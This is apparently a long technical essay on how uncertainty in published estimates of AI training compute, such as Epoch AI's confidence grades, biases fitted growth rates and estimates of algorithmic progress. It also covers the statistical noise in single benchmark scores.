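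The second method multiplies chip time by peak speed and utilisation. In the earlier ImageGPT example it gave 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, but the utilisation of 0.3 and the peak speed both rest on assumptions. Peak speed depends on the number format, because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, and the developer did not say which format it used. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers because a major company had trained the model in 2020. For MedBERT, a medical model trained for a week on a single chip of the same type, Epoch estimates that the answer could change by a factor of 4 depending on the format and whether the developer used the chip's fastest circuits, neither of which is known.

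Utilisation is usually the weak point, as Epoch has a value for only 63 models. In a 2022 summary of their guidance, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, but said they were unsure which rate was best. Epoch now estimates utilisation from comparable models of the same period. It prefers to count operations when it can, because counting doesn't require a utilisation figure.

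For Llama 2-70B, the hardware method gives an estimate 8% lower than the counting method does. Meta reported 1.72 million chip-hours, which comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 40%. The two methods would agree at a utilisation of about 43%.

When neither method is possible, Epoch can estimate compute from benchmark scores, using the curves of score against compute described earlier. The estimate depends on how efficiently the developer turned compute into ability, which is uncertain. For leading language models from 2024, Epoch tried to limit this uncertainty by fitting the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

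Some training compute estimates are closer to informed guesses. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on its own estimates for Anthropic's smaller models and the size of other companies' largest models at the time.

### From confidence grades to measurement SDs

Epoch gives most models a confidence grade, which it defines as a 90% interval. In a normal distribution, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre, so dividing the base-10 logarithm of the grade's factor by 1.645 gives the standard deviation of the measurement error. For ±3×, this is 0.477/1.645, or 0.29 powers of ten.

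| Grade | 90% range | Measurement SD | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3× | 0.29 | The developer reported compute, or left out only utilisation |
| Likely | ±10× | 0.61 | The number format is also unclear, as for MedBERT |
| Speculative | ±31× | 0.91 | Hardware and training time come from second-hand reports, as for OpenAI's GPT-4 |

These values are reasonable defaults for `tau`, but they will often be too large. Epoch gives each model one grade for three fields (compute, parameters and dataset size), based on the most uncertain of them. That is typically compute, but not always. If a developer publishes its compute but says little about its data, an almost exact compute figure can get a low grade.

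The grades are also coarse. A figure copied from a developer's paper and a figure based on a guessed utilisation can both be graded Confident. If utilisation is between 0.3 and 0.5 with 90% probability and everything else is known, the measurement SD is only about 0.07. Claude Opus 4 is graded Speculative, which allows a factor of 31 either way, but Epoch writes in its notes that Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that range is treated as a 90% interval, the SD is 0.18, compared with 0.91 under the grade. Where the notes contain a range, an analyst should use it instead of the grade.

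According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the grades became 90% intervals only in June 2024, so the conversion does not apply to grades in copies of the database downloaded before then.

### The published growth rates

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone systems released between 1952 and 2022. They found that compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every 5.6 months afterwards, or 4.4× a year. They fitted a separate line to a group of exceptionally large models that began with DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo in late 2015. Compute in that group grew more slowly, though from a much higher level.

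In a 2024 update with 333 estimates, Epoch AI concluded that training compute was growing 4–5× a year. Its later regression used 428 notable models, the newest from September 2025. The growth rate is 4.7× a year in the regression's table but 4.4× in the headline on the same page. The latest figure, from Epoch AI in November 2026, is 5× a year (90% interval 4× to 6×) for language models that were among the five largest when released.

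| Analysis | Models | Period | Growth a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 3.8–5.3× (95%) |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models | Late 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 1.6–3.0× (95%) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 333 notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× (90%) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at each date | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× (90%) |
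| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at each date, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× (90%) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× (90%) |
| Epoch AI, later regression | 428 notable models | 2010–September 2025 | 4.7× | 4.3–5.2× (90%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Five largest language models at each date | Since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× (90%) |

The choice of which models to include matters more here than measurement error. The intervals for all notable models and for the ten largest do not overlap, even though both rows cover the same years and come from the same database. An interval for a growth rate does not cover the uncertainty from this choice. Language models show the fastest growth because they started small and caught up with the largest systems in other fields around 2020.

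### Whether anyone counted the noise twice

Sevilla and colleagues added noise to compute estimates that were already noisy, which counts measurement error twice, as in the earlier example. In each of 1,000 bootstrap samples, they multiplied every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, drawn evenly on a log scale. They chose a factor of 2 because two estimation methods had differed by about that much on a few papers.

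The added noise made little difference. Its standard deviation is 0.17 powers of ten, while the 98 models scatter around their line by more than one power of ten, so their interval is only about 1% too wide. The large-scale models lie much closer to their own line, and their interval is about 8% too wide if their dates were spread evenly.

Epoch's 2024 update used the bootstrap without extra noise, and the 428-model regression used the slope's ordinary standard error. Both methods are correct if errors are independent. The page for the later regression lists two assumptions, that the estimates are unbiased and that noise does not substantially invalidate the findings. The assumption about noise is safe if the noise is independent, but the assumption about bias is much stronger, because estimating the trend accurately requires any bias to stay constant over time.

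In the 2024 update, Epoch predicted each notable model's compute from a line fitted to other models. The mean squared error was 3.27, so a typical prediction missed by 1.8 powers of ten. If every compute estimate had independent measurement error with an SD of 0.61, the value for a Likely grade, that error would account for only 11% of the mean squared error. Most of the scatter therefore comes from real differences between notable models, which range from small academic projects to the largest commercial ones.

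The mean squared error was 0.53 for the ten largest models at each date, excluding the two AlphaGo systems. Errors of the size implied by the Confident grade would account for 16% of it, and those implied by the Likely grade for 70%. Errors of the size implied by the Speculative grade have a variance of 0.82, which is larger than the mean squared error itself. Selecting the ten largest models reduces the scatter, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that independent errors of that size are not typical of these models. Either the Speculative grade overstates the error in compute, or many of the errors are shared across models and shift the points together.

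Estimating a total, unlike estimating a slope, requires adding measurement uncertainty explicitly. Epoch AI estimated how much the Chinese company MiniMax spent on training in 2025. One video model, Hailuo 02, made up about 40% of that spending, and the 90% interval for its cost was $5 million to $51 million. A sum over a few models has no residuals from which to estimate the error, so Epoch had to simulate it.

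### One very wrong reading

The usual formulas assume moderate errors, but compute estimates sometimes change by far more. Sevilla and colleagues recount that Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled, because OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. That comparison puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch's table for the 428-model regression lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 300 times lower.

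The implied growth between the two models is 1.2× a year with the old figure and more than 10× a year with the new one. The two figures differ by 2.5 orders of magnitude, well outside even a Speculative range. This may be partly because they count different things, since most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating games to generate training data.

In the 2024 update, Epoch excluded AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master from its preferred trend for the largest models, calling the two unrepresentative of modern machine learning. Including them lowered the best-fit growth rate since 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3× a year. An analyst who doesn't want to drop models by hand can replace the normal distribution in the measurement model with a Student-t distribution, whose heavier tails give readings far from the line much less influence on the slope.

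### A drift that the residuals cannot show

Suppose a developer releases one large model every two months for five years. The 30 models' true compute grows 5× a year with an intrinsic scatter of 0.4, and every reading has a measurement SD of 0.29. The readings then scatter around the line by √(0.4² + 0.29²), or 0.494. The square root of Σ(t − t̄)² is 7.90 for these release dates, so the standard error of the slope is 0.494/7.90, or 0.0625 powers of ten a year. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.70, which in growth factors is about 3.8× to 6.6×. With exact compute figures the interval would be 4.0× to 6.3×, so independent measurement error widens it only slightly.

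Suppose the readings also share a bias that changes steadily over the five years. The analyst doesn't know its direction and gives the total change a standard deviation of 0.3 powers of ten, a factor of 2. This adds an uncertainty of 0.3/5, or 0.06 a year, to the slope. The combined standard error is √(0.0625² + 0.06²), or 0.087, and the interval widens to about 3.4× to 7.4×.

If the bias rises by 0.3, the fitted growth rate will average 5.7× a year, and if it falls by 0.3, the rate will average 4.4×. In both cases the residuals have the same standard deviation of 0.49 and show no curve or other sign of the drift. Collecting ten times as many models over the same period would shrink the interval to 4.6–5.5× if the errors were independent. With the drift, it would still be 3.8–6.6×, the same as for 30 models with independent errors alone.

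In Stan, the shared-error parameter `delta` can stand for the total change over the five years, with `t` counted in years from the middle of the period:

```stan
delta ~ normal(0, 0.3);
y_meas ~ normal(a + b * t + delta * t / 5,
                sqrt(square(sigma) + square(tau)));
```

If the analyst takes `tau` from the grades, a Speculative figure in the example gets about a quarter of the weight of a Confident one.

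Drift affects the estimated growth rate less over a longer period because the same total drift is spread over more years. Allowing for total drift with an SD of 0.3 over the 15 years of the 428-model regression widens its 90% interval only slightly, from 4.3–5.2× to 4.2–5.3×. Over the roughly six years of data on the largest language models, the same drift widens Epoch's range from 4–6× to about 3.8–6.6×.

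A sudden change in measurement error late in the period can distort the growth estimate more than a gradual one. If readings are accurate for three years and then half the true value for the last two, the example's fitted growth averages 4.1× instead of 5×. The residuals would bend slightly, but a real slowdown would bend them in the same way.

### Where drift could come from

Falling disclosure is the most obvious candidate, although the evidence is mixed. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), only 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023 have a compute figure. But the number with a figure has grown by 18% a year since 2010, compared with 12% for all notable base models, so coverage has improved over that period. The problem is with the largest training runs. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as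 the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth of 5× a year would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Either growth in the largest runs has slowed or developers have not disclosed enough about them.

If developers mainly withhold compute figures for their largest models, the remaining recent points will be too low on average and the fitted growth will be too slow. This is a missing-data problem, but it lowers the slope as a downward drift in the estimates would, and the measurement model cannot correct it without an assumption about the missing values.

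Estimates of the same large recent model's training compute can be far apart. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports outside estimates of xAI's largest run ranging from around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The last model in a series has a lot of leverage on the fitted growth rate. In the example, overestimating only that model's compute by a factor of ten raises the rate from 5.0× to 5.5×.

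Guessing compute by analogy also makes real departures from the trend harder to see. When an estimator places a secretive developer's model near its competitors', the figure partly reflects the existing trend, so the points lie too close to the trend line. Epoch's 2024 update checked its growth rate by extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4× a year, which predicted 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model at the time of GPT-4's release, against an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. If GPT-4's Speculative grade is accurate, this is weak confirmation, because a range of a factor of 31 either way around that estimate is consistent with growth since GPT-3 of anything from 1.3× to 15× a year.

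Utilisation has probably drifted too. When Epoch AI split compute growth into faster chips, more chips and longer training, it found that utilisation had risen by 1.1× a year among the 22 models with a utilisation figure (90% interval 1.0–1.2×). This is about the same rise as in the earlier example, where assuming constant utilisation made growth of 5× look like 4.5×. A rise of 1.2× a year would make it look like 4.2×. The actual effect must be smaller, because operation counts do not use utilisation and Epoch matches its assumption to models of the same period. However, the 2022 guidance to assume 30% for language models and 40% for others could have caused some drift as the field moved from image models to language models.

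Wrong assumptions about number formats can bias the estimated growth rate in the other direction. According to Epoch's documentation, models trained before 2019 typically used 32-bit numbers, so an estimator can assume that format when a paper doesn't state one. Chips run more slowly with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers, so the hardware method underestimates compute if an early developer actually used 16-bit numbers. It overestimates compute if the estimator assumed 16-bit numbers for a later developer who still used 32-bit. Both errors make growth look faster. Epoch also counts operations equally regardless of number length. This is consistent, but measuring useful arithmetic would require a further adjustment that changes over time.

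The newest source of drift is post-training, in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text in pre-training and teach it to reason and follow instructions. In an article written with staff from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI reports that pre-training used to take 90–99% of training compute, so ignoring the rest had little effect on estimates. Compute for reasoning training then grew about tenfold every three to five months, a pace that could not last long. Epoch's figures are meant to include post-training, but developers do not always disclose how much compute it used, and OpenAI did not do so for its reasoning model o1.

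Epoch's table lists DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 at 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its base model V3 at 3.4 × 10²⁴, so leaving out R1's additional training would make the figure too low by only 0.07 powers of ten. But if a developer uses as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, a figure that covers only pre-training is half the true value, an error of 0.30 powers of ten. If errors of that size became common in the last two years of a five-year series, they would produce the drop from 5× to 4.1× described above.

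Epoch's definition of training compute also excludes some compute, such as that used to generate synthetic training text. For Microsoft's phi-4, a relatively extreme case, this was equal to about 25% of the pre-training compute. When a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the usual count also omits the larger model's training. Both practices have become more common, so a forecaster who treats Epoch's figures as all the compute behind a model will have an undercount that grows over time.

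Omitted large models, understated utilisation and hidden post-training make growth look too slow, while wrong number formats and benchmark-based estimates can make it look too fast. The first three biases seem more important for recent models, which is a reason to centre the prior for `delta` slightly below zero. A centre of −0.1 over five years would raise an estimate of 5.0× a year to 5.2×, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

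Better evidence on drift would have to come from models like Llama 2-70B, whose training compute can be estimated both from an operation count and from hardware. If the difference between the two estimates trended up or down over time, at least one of the methods would be drifting. This comparison would not reveal an error common to both methods, such as omitting post-training.

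## Algorithmic progress when compute is the uncertain predictor

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given performance. It comes from better architectures, better-tuned training and cleaner data, and the data may account for much of it. At 3× a year, a model needs a third of the compute that an equally good model needed a year earlier.

The usual way to estimate the rate is to regress performance on log compute and release date together:

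P = α + b·x + g·t + v.

*P* is a measure of performance that rises roughly linearly with log compute, *x* is the base-10 log of true compute, *t* is the date in years, and *v* is everything else. The coefficient *b* is the gain in *P* from ten times as much compute, and *g* is the gain from a year of better methods at fixed compute. A year of progress in methods therefore raises *P* as much as multiplying compute by 10^(*g*/*b*). If *b* is 10 points and *g* is 4.8 points, that factor is 10^0.48, or about 3× a year.

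Estimates of algorithmic progress use compute as a predictor, so errors in compute can bias them. In the earlier estimates of compute growth, compute was the outcome.

### Why the estimated rate comes out too high

Let true log compute grow by γ a year and scatter around that trend with standard deviation σₓ. The analyst sees w = x + e, where *e* is classical error with measurement SD τ. The regression already includes the date, so it learns about compute only from differences between models released at the same time. The reliability ratio that matters is therefore the one at a given date:

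λ = σₓ² / (σₓ² + τ²).

For a model released at *t*, the best guess of its true log compute is the trend value plus λ times the distance of its reading from the trend. Putting that guess into the equation for *P* gives

coefficient on compute = λb

coefficient on date = g + γb(1 − λ).

The first line is ordinary attenuation. The second shows where the lost effect goes. Newer models use more compute, so the date picks up part of what compute did. Dividing the second by the first gives

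estimated rate = (g/b + γ(1 − λ)) / λ.

If true progress is 3× a year, compute grows 4.5× a year, σₓ is 0.6 and τ is 0.29 (the value for Epoch's Confident grade), then λ is 0.81. The estimated progress is (0.477 + 0.653 × 0.19)/0.81 = 0.74 powers of ten a year, or about 5.5× a year.

| Spread of compute at a given date | Measurement SD | λ | Estimated progress (true value 3×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 3.1× |
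| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 5.5× |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 44× |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 3.7× |
| 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 7.9× |

More simply, the estimated rate plus γ equals (g/b + γ)/λ. In the example, better algorithms and more compute together have the same effect as multiplying compute by 3 × 4.5 = 13.5 each year. Classical error inflates the logarithm of that total by 1/λ, and the whole excess appears in the estimate of algorithmic progress. An analyst who knows λ and γ can correct the bias by hand.

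A Stan program does the same correction if the population distribution of true compute includes the date:

```stan
x ~ normal(gamma0 + gamma1 * t, sigma_x);
x_meas ~ normal(x, tau);
y ~ normal(alpha + b * x + g * t, sigma);
```

The analyst then computes `g / b` in every posterior draw. The resulting interval usually has a long upper tail, because the ratio becomes very large in draws where `b` is close to zero.

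### Which kind of error compute figures carry

With Berkson error the bias disappears. If x = w + e, and *e* is unrelated to both the reading and the date, then

P = α + b·w + g·t + (b·e + v).

Both coefficients are right on average, and the estimate in the example averages 3× instead of 5.5×.

Epoch's compute figures contain both Berkson and classical error. Assuming a utilisation rate produces Berkson error, and basing the assumption on models from the same period keeps this error roughly unrelated to date. A second-hand report of how many chips a developer used, as for GPT-4, is a noisy measurement of a true number, so its error is closer to classical. If each kind contributes half of the error variance in the example, the estimate averages 4.2×. Open models with published parameter and token counts have little error of either kind, so the bias should be worst in regressions that rely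 heavily on closed frontier models.

Drift biases the estimate of algorithmic progress whichever kind of error accompanies it. If measured compute falls behind true compute by 0.044 powers of ten a year, as in the earlier example of rising utilisation, the regression includes that gap in algorithmic progress, and the estimate rises from 3× to 3.3× a year. Compute that developers leave out of their published figures, such as undisclosed post-training, is mistaken for algorithmic progress in the same way.

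Compute figures inferred from benchmark scores do more harm than noise, because they already assume the relationship that the regression is meant to estimate. As in the earlier example, a regression on such figures returns the slope of the line used to infer them. If the regression includes the date, it gives the date a coefficient of zero, and so finds no algorithmic progress regardless of how much there was. If whoever infers the figures instead shifts the line each year to allow for 3× progress, the regression returns 3×. When only some rows in a dataset are inferred this way, they bias the results towards the same assumptions. Epoch AI advises leaving these figures out, which analysts can do by filtering on a database field that records the estimation method. The filter will miss informal guesses that a model must be large because it performed well.

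### Estimates from regressions

Later work usually starts from the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on standard collections of text, which measure how well a model predicts the next word. They fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts this score from parameter count and dataset size, and let the effective value of both grow exponentially with the date. After comparing about 90 versions of the equation, they estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), a 2.7-fold reduction each year.

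Their equation treats parameter counts and dataset sizes as exact. That is a fair approximation for models from research papers, and the analysis excluded models missing either number. They were more concerned that algorithms and scale had improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The shared trend also makes measurement errors more harmful, because λ is lower when compute varies less at a given date.

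Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more general objection. Developers in the same year differ in the quality of their algorithms, and they choose how much data and compute to use knowing how good those algorithms are. If the best algorithms go with the largest runs, the regression credits scale with some of their effect and underestimates progress. If good algorithms let a developer win with a smaller run, it overestimates progress. Write *q* for the hidden quality, in powers of ten of compute. Whitfill's formula for the bias in the rate becomes

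−(g/b + γ) · cov(w, q) / (var(w at a given date) + cov(w, q)).

Measurement error is a special case. With classical error, true compute is w − e, so −e takes the place of *q*, the covariance is −τ², and the bias is (g/b + γ)·τ²/σₓ². In the example, the bias is 0.26 orders of magnitude, the difference between 3× and 5.5×. With Berkson error, the covariance is zero, so there is no bias.

Whitfill notes that the exponent on dataset size is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill suggests that they overstated the logarithmic rate of progress by a factor of nine, which would reduce 3× a year to 1.13×. But this calculation corrects only the exponent. Under Whitfill's formula, a bias that shrank the exponent that much would also have shifted the lost effect of data onto the date. Correcting for both makes the estimated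 progress in data efficiency negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts their growth at 2.5× a year. So neither selection nor measurement error can explain the whole gap between the exponents. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated progress from a single capability scale built from many benchmarks. Their main method largely avoids attenuation. They first measured the gain from extra compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models trained by one recipe. Operation counts for such models are nearly exact. They then subtracted the contribution of compute from each frontier model's capability and regressed the remainder on date. Errors in compute are then part of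 the outcome, so independent errors do not bias the slope. They estimated progress at 6× a year, with a range of 1× to 50× across the families because the compute coefficient varied from 0.12 to 0.20.

They also ran the ordinary regression on log compute and date, which treats the compute figures as exact, and got 20× a year (95% interval 7× to 40×). Its coefficients imply a gain from compute of about 0.12, against an average of 0.17 within the Llama families. If attenuation caused the whole difference, λ would be about 0.74. With compute growing 4.5× a year, correcting the 20× estimate for that λ gives 6×, the same as the main method.

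Measurement error probably explains part of the gap between 20× and 6×, but it would have to be large to explain all of it. The measurement SD would have to be 60% of the true spread at a given date, which is 0.36 if the spread is 0.6 and 0.6 if the spread is 1. An SD of 0.6 would mean that every compute figure deserved only a Likely grade and that all of the error was classical. Hidden differences in quality could also have lowered the coefficient, which is 0.12 for the Llama 3.1 family alone.

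When they left the date out of the first step and fitted one line through all models with a compute figure, the coefficient rose to 0.22 and estimated progress at the capability frontier fell to 2.7× a year, because some of the gains from better algorithms were counted as gains from compute.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used far more models, 809 released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression predicts the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, with separate effects for three periods and for the main developers. Progress shared by all developers came to 7.5× between the first period and the last, or roughly 3.5× a year, since the centres of those periods are about 1.6 years apart.

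Most of these models are open, so their compute comes from an operation count. For 16 models, mainly large closed ones, the inputs are a third party's estimates. Mertens and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they reran the analysis without those 16, but individual results can still depend on such estimates. For example, Mertens and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, about eight times Epoch's figure for the largest known training run. Their decomposition makes the model look inefficient, 1.3 points of log-odds worse than Llama 2-70B after allowing for scale, date and developer. If the compute figure were ten times too high, that error alone would account for 0.8 of the 1.3 points.

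Their subset results also look like attenuation. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, the coefficient on log compute is 0.47, against 1.10 among the 61 smaller ones. The implied progress over the whole window is about 51× for the larger models and 1.7× for the smaller. Guessed compute figures are concentrated among large closed models, and splitting the sample by compute narrows the spread of compute within each half, so a lower λ for the larger models is plausible. But algorithmic gains that grow with scale would produce the same pattern, and the estimate for the smaller models is too imprecise to distinguish from no progress.

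### The case for much faster catch-up

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) estimated how quickly the compute other developers need to reach a known level of capability falls. Scher combined Epoch's compute figures with scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each of several score thresholds, Scher fitted a line to log compute over time, using only the models that reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model that had reached it. The median slope was a 16× reduction per year, and a weighted average of the slopes gave 57×. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

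This method makes compute the outcome again, but it loses the usual protection against measurement error because it keeps only the lowest readings. Scher points out that when estimates are noisy, models whose compute is recorded as too low can set the trend. Early versions of the analysis gave rates such as 200× because a couple of database entries were wrong. There is some sign of the same effect when results are compared by compute grade. The median slope is 13× with only Confident figures, 16× with Likely ones added, and 70× with all figures, although the weighted average changes much less (47×, 57× and 55×).

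The high rates probably come mostly from real differences between models and from picking the best of them, rather than from ordinary noise. Mertens and colleagues found that, for the same developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as efficient at turning compute into performance as models at the 10th. If that scatter is normal, its standard deviation is 0.63 powers of ten, and the most efficient of ten models will beat the average by a factor of about nine even with no progress over time. If the scatter includes compute errors with a standard deviation of 0.29, removing them would divide that factor of nine by only about 1.3. In the same data, the least compute that any major developer needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, or about 8,000-fold with small developers included, while shared progress was 7.5-fold. The least compute is the relevant quantity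 for someone worried about who can copy a dangerous capability with few resources, but its fall greatly overstates how fast methods in general improve.

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first replied that the result was due to two large, inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a median of 16× and a weighted average of 44×, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah also objected that the slopes for different thresholds ranged from 1.2× to 19,000× a year even with Confident figures, which suggested that the method was unreliable. One slope of 30,000× began with Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with much less estimated compute. Shah also argued that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, and that reasoning models replace some training compute with compute at the time of use.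 Even so, Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up.

One comparison in Scher's post has almost no compute error, because Alibaba published the parameter and token counts of both models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second model came out seven and a half months later and scored higher with about an eleventh of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 47× reduction in compute per year. But it reasons before it answers and produced about seven times as much text on the same tests, so better measurement of training compute would not settle how much of that gain to call algorithmic progress.

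### Where the estimates stand in 2026

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed these results in 2026 and gave a best guess for algorithmic progress of 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. It called Whitfill's objection potentially devastating. It also reported a wider interval for the 2024 estimate, 1.5× to 64×, after the data were updated.

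| Source | Method | Progress a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Scaling law with date | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Compute coefficient from Llama families | 6× | 1–50× across families |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Least compute for a fixed capability | 10× | 2–400× across capability levels |
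| Mertens and colleagues | Regression with period and developer effects | About 3.5× | |
| Scher | Least compute for a fixed score | 16× (median) | 2–200× (80%, around a best guess of 20×) |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from the literature | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Experiments avoid both measurement error and selection, because the researchers train the models themselves and know the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) uses experiments to compare older and newer methods. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the gains from all the innovations studied come to 2.23× a year. The extrapolation covers at least five powers of ten, and the researchers did not test better data or post-training. If gains grow with scale, a regression with a single fixed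 rate of progress is wrong even when every compute figure is exact.

The disagreement also appears in policy and forecasting work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites 2–6× a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites 3× to 60×. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI research could keep accelerating with no extra chips or staff. One condition is that the returns to research in efficiency exceed 1, and the estimate is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. The returns are proportional to the logarithm of that rate, so using 5.5× when the true rate was 3× would overstate them by about 55%. If the model's input had an error of that size, correcting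 it would lower 1.07 to 0.69.

### Training compute as a stand-in for research compute

Forecasts of this kind also need to know how easily compute can replace human researchers. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution *s*, the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labour rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61, and a value below 1 means that extra compute makes up poorly for a shortage of researchers. The regression behind such estimates is

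ln(K/L) = constant + s·ln(wage / price of compute),

where *K* is research compute and *L* is research labour.

Developers do not publish their research compute, so when Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity in 2025, they had to work from the training compute of models in Epoch's database. A critic objected that their method gave OpenAI about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of research compute for 2023 and 2024, worth about $30 million, when the company had spent at least $1 billion on research in 2024 alone.

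The reply was that even a huge error need not matter. If true research compute is *q* times the figure used, ln *q* changes only the constant, and the coefficient is still *s*. For the same reason, an equal proportional error in every compute figure leaves the growth rate of compute unchanged. Because compute is part of the outcome, *q* can vary, as long as it is unrelated to the ratio of wages to compute prices.

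That condition is doubtful, because chips have become cheaper per operation over the same years that developers changed how they divide compute between experiments and final training runs. Suppose wages relative to compute prices rise by 50% a year and *q* rises by 10% a year. The estimate of *s* will then be too low by ln 1.1/ln 1.5, or 0.24, so a true elasticity of 0.61 will be estimated as 0.37. If *q* falls by 10% a year instead, the estimate will be 0.87.

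## One benchmark score as a noisy reading of ability

The regressions in the previous section mostly took benchmark scores at face value. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool and the model answers each one once, the standard deviation of its 80% score is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%.

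### What the 2.8 points contain

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits this variance into data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from which questions the benchmark happens to include. Prediction noise comes from randomness in the model's output, which can lead it to get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. The variance is all data noise if the model always gets the same 160 questions right, and all prediction noise if it has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly.

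Real models are somewhere in between. Wang found that their chances of success across questions roughly follow a beta distribution, with most chances close to 0 or 1. This distribution divides the variance equally between its two parts, so each part has an SD of 2.0 points and the total SD is √(2.0² + 2.0²) = 2.8 points.

The usual formula therefore already includes run-to-run randomness, so an analyst who adds a separate allowance for it counts it twice, as with the extra noise in the compute regressions. Averaging ten runs lowers the SD to 2.1 points, but averaging more runs cannot bring it below 2.0.

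In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured prediction noise with 60,000 attempts at the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Scores from single runs of the same system differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The SD could exceed 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's word choices predictable. The beta distribution implies an SD of about 1.6 points for a model that solves half the tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that their power analysis showed that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs, and a gain of 1 point about 36.

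Data noise matters less when two models answer the same questions, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference between their scores is then about the same as that of one score. Here that is 2.8 points, compared with 4.0 if the errors were independent. In a trend fitted to a single fixed benchmark, data noise therefore mostly shifts the line up or down.

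The formula also assumes that questions are independent, but benchmarks often include several questions about one passage. With *m* questions per passage and a correlation ρ between answers about the same passage, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 200 questions come from 40 passages and ρ is 0.2, the factor is 1.8 and the SD is 3.8 points, the same as with 111 independent questions. Wang leaves out this correction but calls it potentially important.

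Grouping questions by passage may still miss some of the dependence between them. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found correlations between questions that no grouping by ability or benchmark fully explained.

### Prompts, graders and test software

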